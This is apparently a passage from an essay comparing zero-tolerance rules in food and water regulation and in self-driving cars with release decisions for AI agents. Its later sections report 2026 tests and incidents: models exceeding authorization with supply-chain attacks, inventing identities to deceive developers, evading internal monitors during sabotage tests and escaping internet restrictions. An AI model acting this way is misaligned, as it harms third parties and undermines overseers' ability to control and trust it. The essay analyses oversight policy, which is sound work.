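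This approach gives the company a new way to cheat or fool itself. Suppose the catch rate falls to 85%, which implies 1.5 serious intrusions a year. The company could repair the monitor, or its analysts could decide that isolation probably stops 95% of missed attempts, not 90%, which would lower the estimate to 0.75 without any change to the agent. They might be right, but they would have revised the figure only because they needed a lower result.

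Revisions that loosen a threshold therefore need stricter rules than those that tighten it. The company could require new test data before any loosening, and approval from someone with no stake in sales. The same problem would arise with the industry-wide capability limits proposed by OpenAI's leaders, who InfoCom reports want the limits to be adjustable as confidence in safety techniques grows. Nuclear operators have less freedom. An applicant submits its technical specifications with a summary of the reasons for them, and once the NRC approves the specifications, they become part of the licence. An operator that later thinks a limit is too strict must persuade the NRC to amend the licence and obey the old limit until then.

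## What happens when regulators set the tolerated level at zero?

Working backwards from tolerated harm gives an impossible requirement when the tolerated level is zero. If the coding agent's company tolerated no serious intrusions, its monitor would need a catch rate of 100%, and no number of tests could confirm that. Food regulators have enforced zero limits for decades by testing samples instead. A food passes if a laboratory using a specified method finds none of the prohibited substance in a set number of samples.

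### How much contamination a zero lets through

Suppose that 1% of the packets in a batch of food are contaminated. An inspector tests 60 packets and rejects the batch if any of them is contaminated. All 60 will be clean about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰), so the batch will probably pass. If 5% of the packets are contaminated, it will pass about 5% of the time. The same zero is much weaker when the inspector tests fewer packets:

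| Packets contaminated | Chance of passing: none in 5 | Chance of passing: none in 60 | Chance of passing: at most one in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| 5% | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The rule in the last column tolerates one contaminated packet, but it rejects a badly contaminated batch far more reliably than a rule that tests five packets and tolerates none. It also rejects fewer almost clean batches. *FDA's Listeria Prevention Public Meeting* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the food scientist Donald Schaffner made a similar argument to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 2026, saying that regulators could protect people better by requiring more samples and allowing a positive result at a very low level.

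The strictness of a zero limit also depends on how small an amount laboratories can detect. *Beyond zero tolerance* (Hanekamp and Kwakman, 2004) quotes a European Commission paper on drug residues in meat and other animal products. In the mid-1960s, laboratories could measure residues down to about 1 milligram per kilogram. By 2004 they could often detect a millionth of that. A zero-tolerance rule from 1965 could therefore have become a million times stricter without any change in its wording or any new evidence of harm.

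According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, public health advocates in the 1970s answered this complaint by saying that better measurement was revealing harms that had always been there. That may be true of some substances, but detecting a trace doesn't show whether it hurts anyone.

### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, is the best-known zero limit in food law. It deems a food additive unsafe in any amount if appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, wanted the clause partly because the FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted him as saying that the door to carcinogens should be "slammed shut and locked".

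The FDA at first thought the clause was unnecessary because its own bill already required proof that an additive was harmless. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, recounts how the Eisenhower administration changed its mind in the two weeks before the House debate. Congress extended the clause to colour additives in 1960 and applied a modified version to animal drugs in 1968. The modified version explicitly defined zero by the test, allowing a cancer-causing drug if approved methods found no residue in the edible parts of the animal.

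Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, gave the main scientific defence of the clause in 1960. The clause left scientists free to judge whether a substance caused cancer in animals. Flemming argued that they had no reliable basis for going further, because nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen.

The clause therefore depends on hazard alone, regardless of how much of the substance people eat or how likely it is to give them cancer. In the 1980s, the FDA tried to approve two dyes with estimated cancer risks of 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. At the lower risk, exposing everyone on Earth would be expected to cause less than one case of cancer. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause allowed no exception for trivial risks.

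### How the clause protected riskier pesticides

The Delaney Clause applied to pesticides indirectly, through processed food. Until 1996, EPA could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks when it set a tolerance, or residue limit, for a raw crop. The same tolerance covered food made from the crop. But if processing concentrated the residue above that level, as drying grapes into raisins can, the law treated the excess as a food additive and the clause applied. In those cases, EPA's policy was to refuse a tolerance for the raw crop too.

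EPA asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the clause's effects. The council's report, *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), found that EPA had used the clause to refuse new pesticides that were weak carcinogens, but never to revoke an existing tolerance. In most cases EPA said it lacked acceptable data on the older products. Farmers therefore went on using old pesticides that posed more risk than the new ones EPA had refused. About 90% of the estimated cancer risk from pesticides in food came from tolerances granted before 1978.

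Some of the older uses carried an estimated lifetime cancer risk as high as 1 in 10,000. Suppose a manufacturer had developed a replacement with a risk of 1 in 10 million, but its residue concentrated in processed food. The clause would have barred the replacement, and consumers would have remained exposed to a risk up to a thousand times greater.

Revoking old tolerances one at a time could also have backfired. Nine fungicides that EPA suspected of causing tumours made up about 90% of fungicide sales, and farmers could generally substitute one for another. If EPA had banned one of them, farmers might have switched to a more dangerous one.

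The council compared four possible rules, using 28 pesticides:

| Rule | Foods that trigger it | Cut in estimated cancer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | All | 100% |
| At most 1 in a million | All | 98% |
| Zero risk | Processed only | 55% |
| At most 1 in a million | Processed only | 35% |

If a pesticide triggered the clause in a processed food, its use on the raw crop would end too. The council emphasized that a one-in-a-million risk limit on all foods would cut risk by 98%, compared with 55% under the clause's zero limit. Most of that difference comes from which foods the rules cover, since about 45% of the estimated risk came from foods with no processed form. When both rules cover the same foods, the zero limit always removes more risk.

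But on all foods, a zero standard removes only two percentage points more than the one-in-a-million rule, and it would revoke all of the tolerances for these pesticides rather than 32% of them. These figures are rough because the council assumed that every residue was at its legal maximum and ignored what farmers would use instead. It asked readers to look at the general pattern.

Turner, who defends the clause, calls the paradox misleading. He points out that the clause never banned every trace of a cancer-causing pesticide, and that EPA could have avoided many conflicts by raising the tolerance for the raw crop. He is right about the law. But raising a tolerance to keep a product from violating a zero limit would be an odd way to protect people from cancer, and that option doesn't explain why EPA had treated old and new pesticides differently.

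### *Les v. Reilly* and the 1996 change

In 1988 EPA announced that it would ignore negligible cancer risks. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, EPA generally defined these as a lifetime risk of at most 1 in a million. EPA had just found that four pesticides cause cancer, but it left in place its rules for their residues in foods such as raisins, tomato products and cottonseed oil.

The petitioners won in *Les v. Reilly* because the judges held that EPA had no discretion once it found that an additive caused cancer. EPA had cited the National Research Council's study to show that an exception would be more sensible, but the court replied that only Congress could change the scheme.

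The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might now face bans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. Former EPA head William Reilly warned that more harmful products might replace low-risk ones.

In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive, so the clause no longer applied to them. The House passed the change 417 to 0. Residues in raw and processed foods now had to meet the same standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The accompanying report equated this with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. Congress also added an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children.

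The bill won support from industry and some environmental groups because it removed a zero limit that covered some foods and tightened the standard for the rest. Turner doubts that regulators can measure a risk of 1 in a million, and asks how many cancers the new law permits. No one had to state that number under the old zero limit. Among some 270 million Americans, a risk of 1 in a million would mean up to 270 cancers over their lifetimes for each pesticide that everyone ate at the limit.

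### Red No. 3

The clause still applies to food and colour additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke its authorization of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. Two studies had found cancer in male rats that received high doses. FDA (2025) said it was acting "as a matter of law". It said the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that the available science did not support claims that the dye puts people at risk.

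Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Red No. 3 Authorizations to Be Revoked* (2025) notes that researchers had found no such cancers in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. These findings made no legal difference, because cancer in one kind of animal is enough for a ban. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes, and drug manufacturers a year longer.

The FDA could have acted much sooner. It had already refused to approve the dye for cosmetics because of the clause, and in 1992 it announced that it would revoke the food uses too. According to Devine News' *FDA revoked authorization for Red Dye No. 3 this year*, it did not follow through because of the resources required. The dye remained legal in food but not in cosmetics for more than 30 years, and the FDA returned to the question only after a petition in 2022.

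### Zero as a goal for drinking water

EPA normally sets a health goal of zero for carcinogens in drinking water, as it does for lead. It regulates lead through an action level, but for other contaminants it usually sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. For benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, the goal is zero and the limit is 5 parts per billion.

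Since 1996, EPA has also been able to choose a looser limit if the benefits of the strictest feasible limit would not justify its costs. It did this for arsenic in 2001, setting the limit at 10 parts per billion although it judged that suppliers could feasibly reach 3.

Better instruments can also lead to tighter limits. In 2024 EPA set limits of 4 parts per trillion for two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, which was about the lowest concentration that laboratories could measure reliably. Before a new instrument can change a supplier's duties, EPA has to propose a new limit, invite comments and publish an estimate of the costs and benefits. The goal of zero makes it harder to claim that water just under the current limit is harmless.

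### Two approaches to Listeria

*Listeria* kills about a fifth of the people who develop the serious form of the illness it causes. After several deadly outbreaks in the 1980s, the FDA adopted zero tolerance for the bacterium in ready-to-eat foods. Under this policy, a food with any detectable *Listeria* counts as adulterated (D'Ambrosio, Schirone and Paparella, 2026, *Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Foods*). The FDA drafted a policy with two risk-based limits in 2008, but it still applies zero tolerance.

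The European Union uses zero only for some foods:

| Ready-to-eat food | Limit |
|---|---|
| Made for infants or special medical purposes | None detected in ten 25-gram samples |
| *Listeria* cannot grow in it | 100 bacteria per gram, in each of five samples |
| *Listeria* can grow, but the producer has shown it will stay within 100 per gram until the use-by date | 100 bacteria per gram, in each of five samples |
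| *Listeria* can grow, and the producer has not shown this | None detected in five 25-gram samples |

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024) extended the zero in the last row to the end of the food's shelf life, from 1 July 2026. Previously, the zero applied only until the food left the producer's control. After that the food had no specific limit, although the bacteria could still multiply before anyone ate it. The European zero is a default, which a producer can replace with a higher limit by showing that its food will stay within that limit. In its guide *What is Listeria monocytogenes*, Ireland's food safety authority (FSAI) expects more foods to fail because of the change, and warns producers to gather their evidence before anyone finds *Listeria*.

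There is good evidence that the risk of illness depends on the number of *Listeria* bacteria in a serving. In a 2015 FDA model, servings with 10,000 bacteria or fewer made up 99.96% of contaminated servings but caused only 3.5% of American cases. A 100-gram serving at the European limit of 100 bacteria per gram contains 10,000. By these figures, a serving above that level is roughly 70,000 times as likely to make someone ill as a contaminated serving at or below it. In an American survey described in Food Engineering's *Listeria and RTE foods*, only eight of the 82 samples that contained *Listeria* exceeded 100 per gram.

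A zero limit on the finished product can also discourage producers from looking for contamination. Researchers quoted in Food Safety News' *Researchers call for change in approach to Listeria in low-risk foods* (2020) say it strongly discourages testing surfaces that touch food, because a positive result can lead to a recall. Henderson gives an example from Martin Wiedmann of Cornell University. A small plant took about 300 samples a year from its premises and found no *Listeria*, but researchers found it in three of the 50 samples they took. If the researchers' rate of 6% had applied to the plant's samples, the chance of 300 clean results would have been about one in 100 million, so the plant was almost certainly sampling places where it was unlikely to find anything.

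Illness rates do not settle which approach is better. *Current Knowledge on Listeria monocytogenes Biofilms in Food-Related Environments* reports 0.24 cases per 100,000 people in the United States in 2015, compared with 0.46 in the EU. The EU rate had risen to 0.69 by 2024. The American zero limit may have helped, but diets, ages and case reporting also differ. The argument for tolerating 100 bacteria per gram is weaker for especially vulnerable people. According to models presented to the FDA, pregnant women and people with certain cancers can face hundreds or thousands of times the risk of healthy adults who eat the same food.

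### Chloramphenicol in shrimp

Chloramphenicol is an antibiotic that can, very rarely, stop a patient's bone marrow from making blood cells. The EU banned its use in food animals because toxicologists could not establish a safe intake. Any detectable residue made food illegal. In 2001 inspectors found it in shrimp from Asia, at roughly 0.1 to 10 micrograms per kilogram. European countries blocked the imports, and some had food destroyed.

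The Dutch public health institute estimated that the cancer risk from eating the shrimp was at least 5,000 times lower than 1 in a million. Hanekamp and Kwakman add that patients had received at least 150 million times as much of the drug as people got from residues in food. They argue that the EU was using a food safety rule to catch fraud. Seafood importers funded their paper, and Kwakman was president of the importers' association, but the institute's risk estimate didn't come from the industry.

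Testing for a residue to catch illegal use is reasonable if the residue has no other likely source. Hanekamp and Kwakman suggest that some chloramphenicol might have come from human medicine that reached the water. A similar problem had already arisen with semicarbazide. Inspectors treated it as proof that farmers had used another group of banned antibiotics, but it could also come from the seals in jar lids. Like the *Salmonella* test at Supreme Beef, a test for semicarbazide couldn't show who was at fault.

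The EU later kept its ban on farmers using chloramphenicol in food animals but set an action level, below which authorities do not treat food as non-compliant. The level was originally 0.3 micrograms per kilogram, the concentration that every official laboratory had to be able to measure, so a shipment no longer failed just because it arrived at a port with a more sensitive laboratory. In 2022 the EU halved the level to 0.15. Food with less can be sold, but repeated traces from the same source lead to an investigation.

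### Which arguments for zero hold up

Defenders of zero are only partly right that it is clear, because the result depends on the number of samples and the sensitivity of the test. Under the Delaney Clause, EPA also spent years assessing whether particular pesticides caused cancer at all, because the tolerated level depended on the answer.

They also say that a zero limit is hard to negotiate away, and the record supports this claim better. Courts twice stopped agencies from making exceptions for small risks. In 1979 the Justice Department told the FDA that if nitrite, a meat preservative, proved to cause cancer, the agency could not remove it gradually. A campaign group that opposed the 1996 compromise argued that "No Cancer" would always be a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer".

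But people can still bargain over whether to apply a zero limit. Congress blocked a ban on saccharin in 1977 and required a warning label, and the FDA left Red No. 3 in food for decades. Turner would reply that Congress should decide how much risk is acceptable. That is a good answer for saccharin, where Congress voted, but not for Red No. 3, where the FDA put off the decision.

The lack of a known safe dose is a good reason to make zero the goal, as EPA does for carcinogens in water. It's a weaker reason to ban every trace, because a small risk can still be better than the alternative. The council's study shows this most clearly for fungicides. The argument also doesn't apply to Red No. 3, since the FDA had concluded that the dye causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that doesn't occur in people.

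A zero limit works best for substances that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Banning chloramphenicol in shrimp farming deprives consumers of little, and a residue may mean that someone broke the law. Even for chloramphenicol, the EU needed an action level above zero so that laboratories would apply the same rule and inspectors could investigate faint traces without having to destroy the food.

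## What does a zero-tolerance goal do to decisions about deploying AI?

A goal of zero serious harm from an AI agent doesn't determine whether a company may release the agent, even though hardly anyone would object to the goal. If zero is a condition of release, it can keep a useful product off the market permanently or let a dangerous one through, depending on what the company counts. Alternatively, a count above zero can simply trigger an inquiry. The AI companies that paused or withheld models in 2026 mostly applied some other standard, which they seldom stated precisely.

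### Zero for the coding agent

The coding agent attempts 100 intrusions a year. Five get past the monitor, and on average half of one does serious damage. If such events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is:

chance of none = e^(−expected number)

| What the company counts | Expected a year | Chance of none in one year | Chance of none in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
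| Attempted intrusions | 100 | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| Attempts that the monitor misses | 5 | 0.7% | Practically nil |
| Serious intrusions | 0.5 | 61% | 8% |

A rule against any attempt forbids the company to deploy the agent. A rule against any serious intrusion would probably let the agent operate for a year, but almost certainly not for five. For a 95% chance of five years without a serious intrusion, the company would have to cut expected intrusions to about 0.01 a year, one-fiftieth of the current rate. If isolation still stopped 90% of missed attempts, the monitor would have to catch 99.9% of all attempts.

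The company also has to check a release condition before release, when it has little data. Suppose it runs a pilot of one million sessions and may release the agent only if nothing bad happens. If it counts serious intrusions, it should expect 0.005 in the pilot, so the agent passes 99.5% of the time. This test is far too lenient, because an agent a hundred times as dangerous would still pass 61% of the time. If the company counts attempts instead, it should expect one in the pilot, so the agent fails 63% of the time. That is arguably too harsh, since the agent meets the harm limit of one serious intrusion a year.

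A zero-tolerance threshold is much easier to apply as a trigger for inquiries. Investigating every serious intrusion would mean starting an inquiry about once every two years, while investigating every attempt the monitor flags would mean starting nearly two a week, which is manageable if most of them are short.

### What it costs to wait for nearly perfect cars

The best-known attempt to estimate the harm done by a near-zero condition is about self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model estimates road deaths each year with and without the cars, using inputs including how much people drive, how quickly they switch to the new cars, and how quickly both kinds of car become safer.

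They ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

| | Release at 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

By 2070 the two fleets are about equally safe and drive similar shares of all miles, so the roughly 520,000 additional deaths from waiting occur in the decades before. Most of these deaths result from the late start, because people replace their cars slowly. Waiting did not save more lives over the long term in any of the 500 scenarios, and at best the two policies saved about the same number.

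RAND says these results follow from the user's assumptions, and that the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. The critical assumption is that cars learn mainly by driving on public roads, so delaying them also slows their improvement. If developers could make them nearly perfect in simulators and small trials by 2025, waiting would do far less harm.

The model also leaves out the public's reaction. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and she thought the right policy probably lay between the two extremes. (Her husband co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the work.)

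A developer also cannot easily prove that its cars have reached either standard. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. If near-perfection were a condition of release, developers could not verify it by test-driving, however good their cars were.

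In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a peer-reviewed comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas. Waymo's own employees did the analysis, and the distance was too short to show whether the cars also reduce deaths. The United States had about one road death per 84 million miles driven in 2024, so average human driving over Waymo's distance would have produced less than one death. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show a death rate below the national average.

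Waymo expanded city by city, which matched neither of RAND's policies, and its cars appear to have been much more than 10% safer by the time they had driven those miles. A gradual release like this gains some of the benefit of starting early while exposing fewer people to an unsafe car.

The case for releasing self-driving cars early applies only partly to AI agents. Human drivers provide a known baseline of deaths, a single crash kills few people, and the RAND model assumes that each year's cars are no worse than the last. For the coding agent, nobody knows how many intrusions would happen without it, one flaw could affect thousands of customers on the same day, and an update can make it more dangerous.

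### What the companies decided in 2026

| Decision | Standard applied | Was it a zero? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training and Astra work, August | Security and monitoring had to meet new requirements | No |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models, September | More safeguards before resuming | As a trigger, in effect |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September | Stronger safeguards, and better behaviour than the previous model | No |
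| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Capability weighed against unauthorized behaviour | No |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment | No |

OpenAI paused work in stages in August. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. When it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, it paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

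OpenAI's stated standard was that monitoring, alignment and security must stay ahead of the risks. This standard compares safeguards with capability and doesn't require an end to incidents. In one of the new requirements, OpenAI assumed failures would happen and designed its network controls so that no single compromise would be enough to give a model unauthorized access to the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety, and that it called the safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

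Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about its own models that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said it did not need a pause on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page risk report. Both companies were asking whether their safeguards were adequate, and neither had published a number outsiders could use to check the answer.

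OpenAI came closest to zero tolerance in September, when it paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Press accounts differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the model in training that had got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. By either account, incidents without known serious damage were enough to stop a great deal of work. They served as a trigger rather than a limit, because they didn't determine what would happen after the pause.

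### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with limits on who could use its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Even at Astra's lower rate, the coding agent's 100 million sessions would produce about 63,000 serious flags a year.

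OpenAI also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI released the model anyway and added monitoring wherever outside customers use it with tools. A rule that no test may show any evasion would have blocked the release.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and published worse results on 28 September. It gave the models a security test inside a simulation, so they could not reach any live systems, and ran them without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on, against targets outside the test's scope:

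| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then explicitly told the models that they could attack only the local systems on a list, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

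Astra got half as many serious flags as Sol in OpenAI's test but completed more than four times as many attacks in AISI's. Both results could be right. OpenAI used everyday coding tasks, while AISI used a hacking exercise in which the models could exceed their authorization, and a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. "Safer than the last model" is therefore a weak standard unless the developer says which test counts. Under a standard of zero unauthorized attacks, Astra and Sol would both have failed AISI's test, and GPT-5.5 would have passed.

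AISI's main caveat is that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation and behaved differently. It still thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The 29.2% figure measures the model's behaviour without OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block such attacks, so it doesn't estimate how often customers will see one.

### A withheld model and a delayed one

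The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was never released to the public. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted it on 28 September over concerns raised by its researchers, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI had not announced how much unauthorized behaviour would disqualify a model, so outsiders can't tell how far 6.1 fell short.

About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company said it had added stricter safeguards against riskier cyber requests and required extra vetting for wider access. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports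 that a version of Astra without the public safeguards broke in on all 12 attempts. Withholding 6.1 therefore gave OpenAI time to improve the controls but did not limit the next model's capability.

Anthropic's delay is harder to classify because news reports disagree about what the company paused. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company paused the general release of new advanced models but has continued to release models in recent months. According to quotes and summaries in other outlets, chief executive Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November is about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic postponed that stage for its next model from November to January.

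Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed the model "primarily in order to give us time" to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It also reports that Anthropic had reassigned dozens of employees to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more.

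Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, so by his account it wasn't a response to a breach of a zero-tolerance goal. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He may have good internal measures of progress, but the reports of his essay mention no test that the company has to pass.

### Delayed benefits and riskier alternatives

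A strict zero-tolerance goal increases total harm when it blocks a product that would prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose the coding agent also repairs flaws in its customers' software, which prevents four serious intrusions a year by human criminals. If the agent causes an average of half an intrusion a year, forbidding it would result in 3.5 more intrusions a year. However, the company cannot measure either number well, and it would profit from overestimating how many intrusions the agent prevents. The victims of the agent's own intrusions might also be people who never chose to use it.

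Withholding a model can leave people with a worse one, as the Delaney Clause left them with old pesticides. This argument for release depends on the older model being riskier, and two serious tests gave opposite results on whether GPT-5.6 Sol is riskier than GPT-6 Astra. Sol got twice as many serious flags, so OpenAI could have argued that withholding Astra would keep customers on a riskier model. But in AISI's tests, Sol completed about a fifth as many attacks as Astra.

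Delay also hurts developers directly. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One day's share price is poor evidence of what moved it, but it doesn't suggest that investors always react badly to caution.

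### Reasons to hide an incident

If one incident closes a product, the company that finds the incident has a strong reason to keep quiet. Suppose closing the coding agent would cost $100 million, and the fine for failing to report is $1 million, the maximum under California's law. If q is the chance that someone else finds out, the company compares:

cost of reporting = $100 million

expected cost of hiding = q × $101 million

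Hiding an incident is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 99%. If reporting led only to a $2 million inquiry, and regulators closed the product only when the company had hidden something, reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 2%. Honest managers won't decide this way, and a scandal can cost more than any fine, but the calculation shows how much the incentive depends on what follows a report.

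A company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it, which is harder to punish because the company has nothing to conceal. A rule that withdrew a model after any breach would have penalized Anthropic for searching its old evaluation runs. By contrast, KTVU notes that Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies until after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

A worse case came in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. The backlash was close to what Kalra had feared, and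 the concealment made it worse.

American aviation handles the problem by keeping efforts to learn from mistakes separate from punishment. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system to which pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, so the aviation regulator doesn't learn who sent them. The regulator also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

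Something similar could work for the coding agent. The company could report missed attempts and harmless escapes without penalty, but serious intrusions and any concealment would not be protected. Aviation mostly protects individuals from punishment for honest mistakes, whereas an AI company that reports hundreds of escapes a year may have a product it ought to withdraw. Protection from fines therefore shouldn't stop a regulator from acting on the reports.

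AISI set a useful example in how it handled its own incident in July. Before publishing its account, it told GitHub, where its agents had misbehaved, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also arranged for METR to review the incident independently. But AISI sells no models, so it had much less to lose by being open than a developer would.

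### When a prohibition makes sense

RAND's calculation adds up deaths across decades, so lives saved later can outweigh lives lost at the start. But a catastrophe from which society couldn't recover would prevent those later benefits, and no one could learn from it to improve the next version. Small risks also accumulate. If each new frontier model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a catastrophe, 50 models together would carry a chance of about 5%.

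I think this is a sound argument for forbidding some systems, at least until someone shows that the risk is far below one in a thousand. It applies much less to the coding agent's ordinary intrusions, which do real but limited damage that victims can usually repair. A regulator who treated both kinds of harm as equally intolerable would spend a lot of effort on intrusions that a good monitor and a repair team could handle.

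Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI seem to think their companies' newest systems are closer to the catastrophic kind. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that employees doubt whether the most advanced unreleased models can be released safely, and that some of these models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. Both companies accept a prohibition in principle. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, and UA.News reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than sacrifice human control to create it. Neither statement specifies what evidence would oblige the company to stop.

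Defenders of strict rules say that if a rule requires managers to balance risk against benefit, commercial pressure will influence them, because they will do the balancing while a competitor is about to launch. Events in August 2026 offer some support for fixing the rule in advance. OpenAI's framework had committed it to act at the Critical threshold before anyone knew which model would reach it or what a pause would cost, and the company did pause work. But the framework required only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as judged by OpenAI, and Astra was on general release within four weeks of the first warning. A company can also rewrite its own strict rule, as Anthropic did in February.

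A prohibition is easier to keep and to check when it covers the company's actions, because the company controls those completely. A company can guarantee that it never runs a model with tools while the monitor is off, and an inspector can verify this from the logs, whereas nobody can guarantee that the model will attempt no intrusions. OpenAI's monitoring requirement for Astra is one such rule. Another is Anthropic's rule against using a newly trained model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days.

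A single unmonitored run would breach OpenAI's rule even if the model did nothing wrong. That strictness is reasonable because an unmonitored run was part of what went wrong in July, and because obeying the rule doesn't depend on luck. A company that broke it would have no good excuse, whereas a company whose agent was expected to cause 0.5 intrusions and caused one could plausibly blame bad luck.
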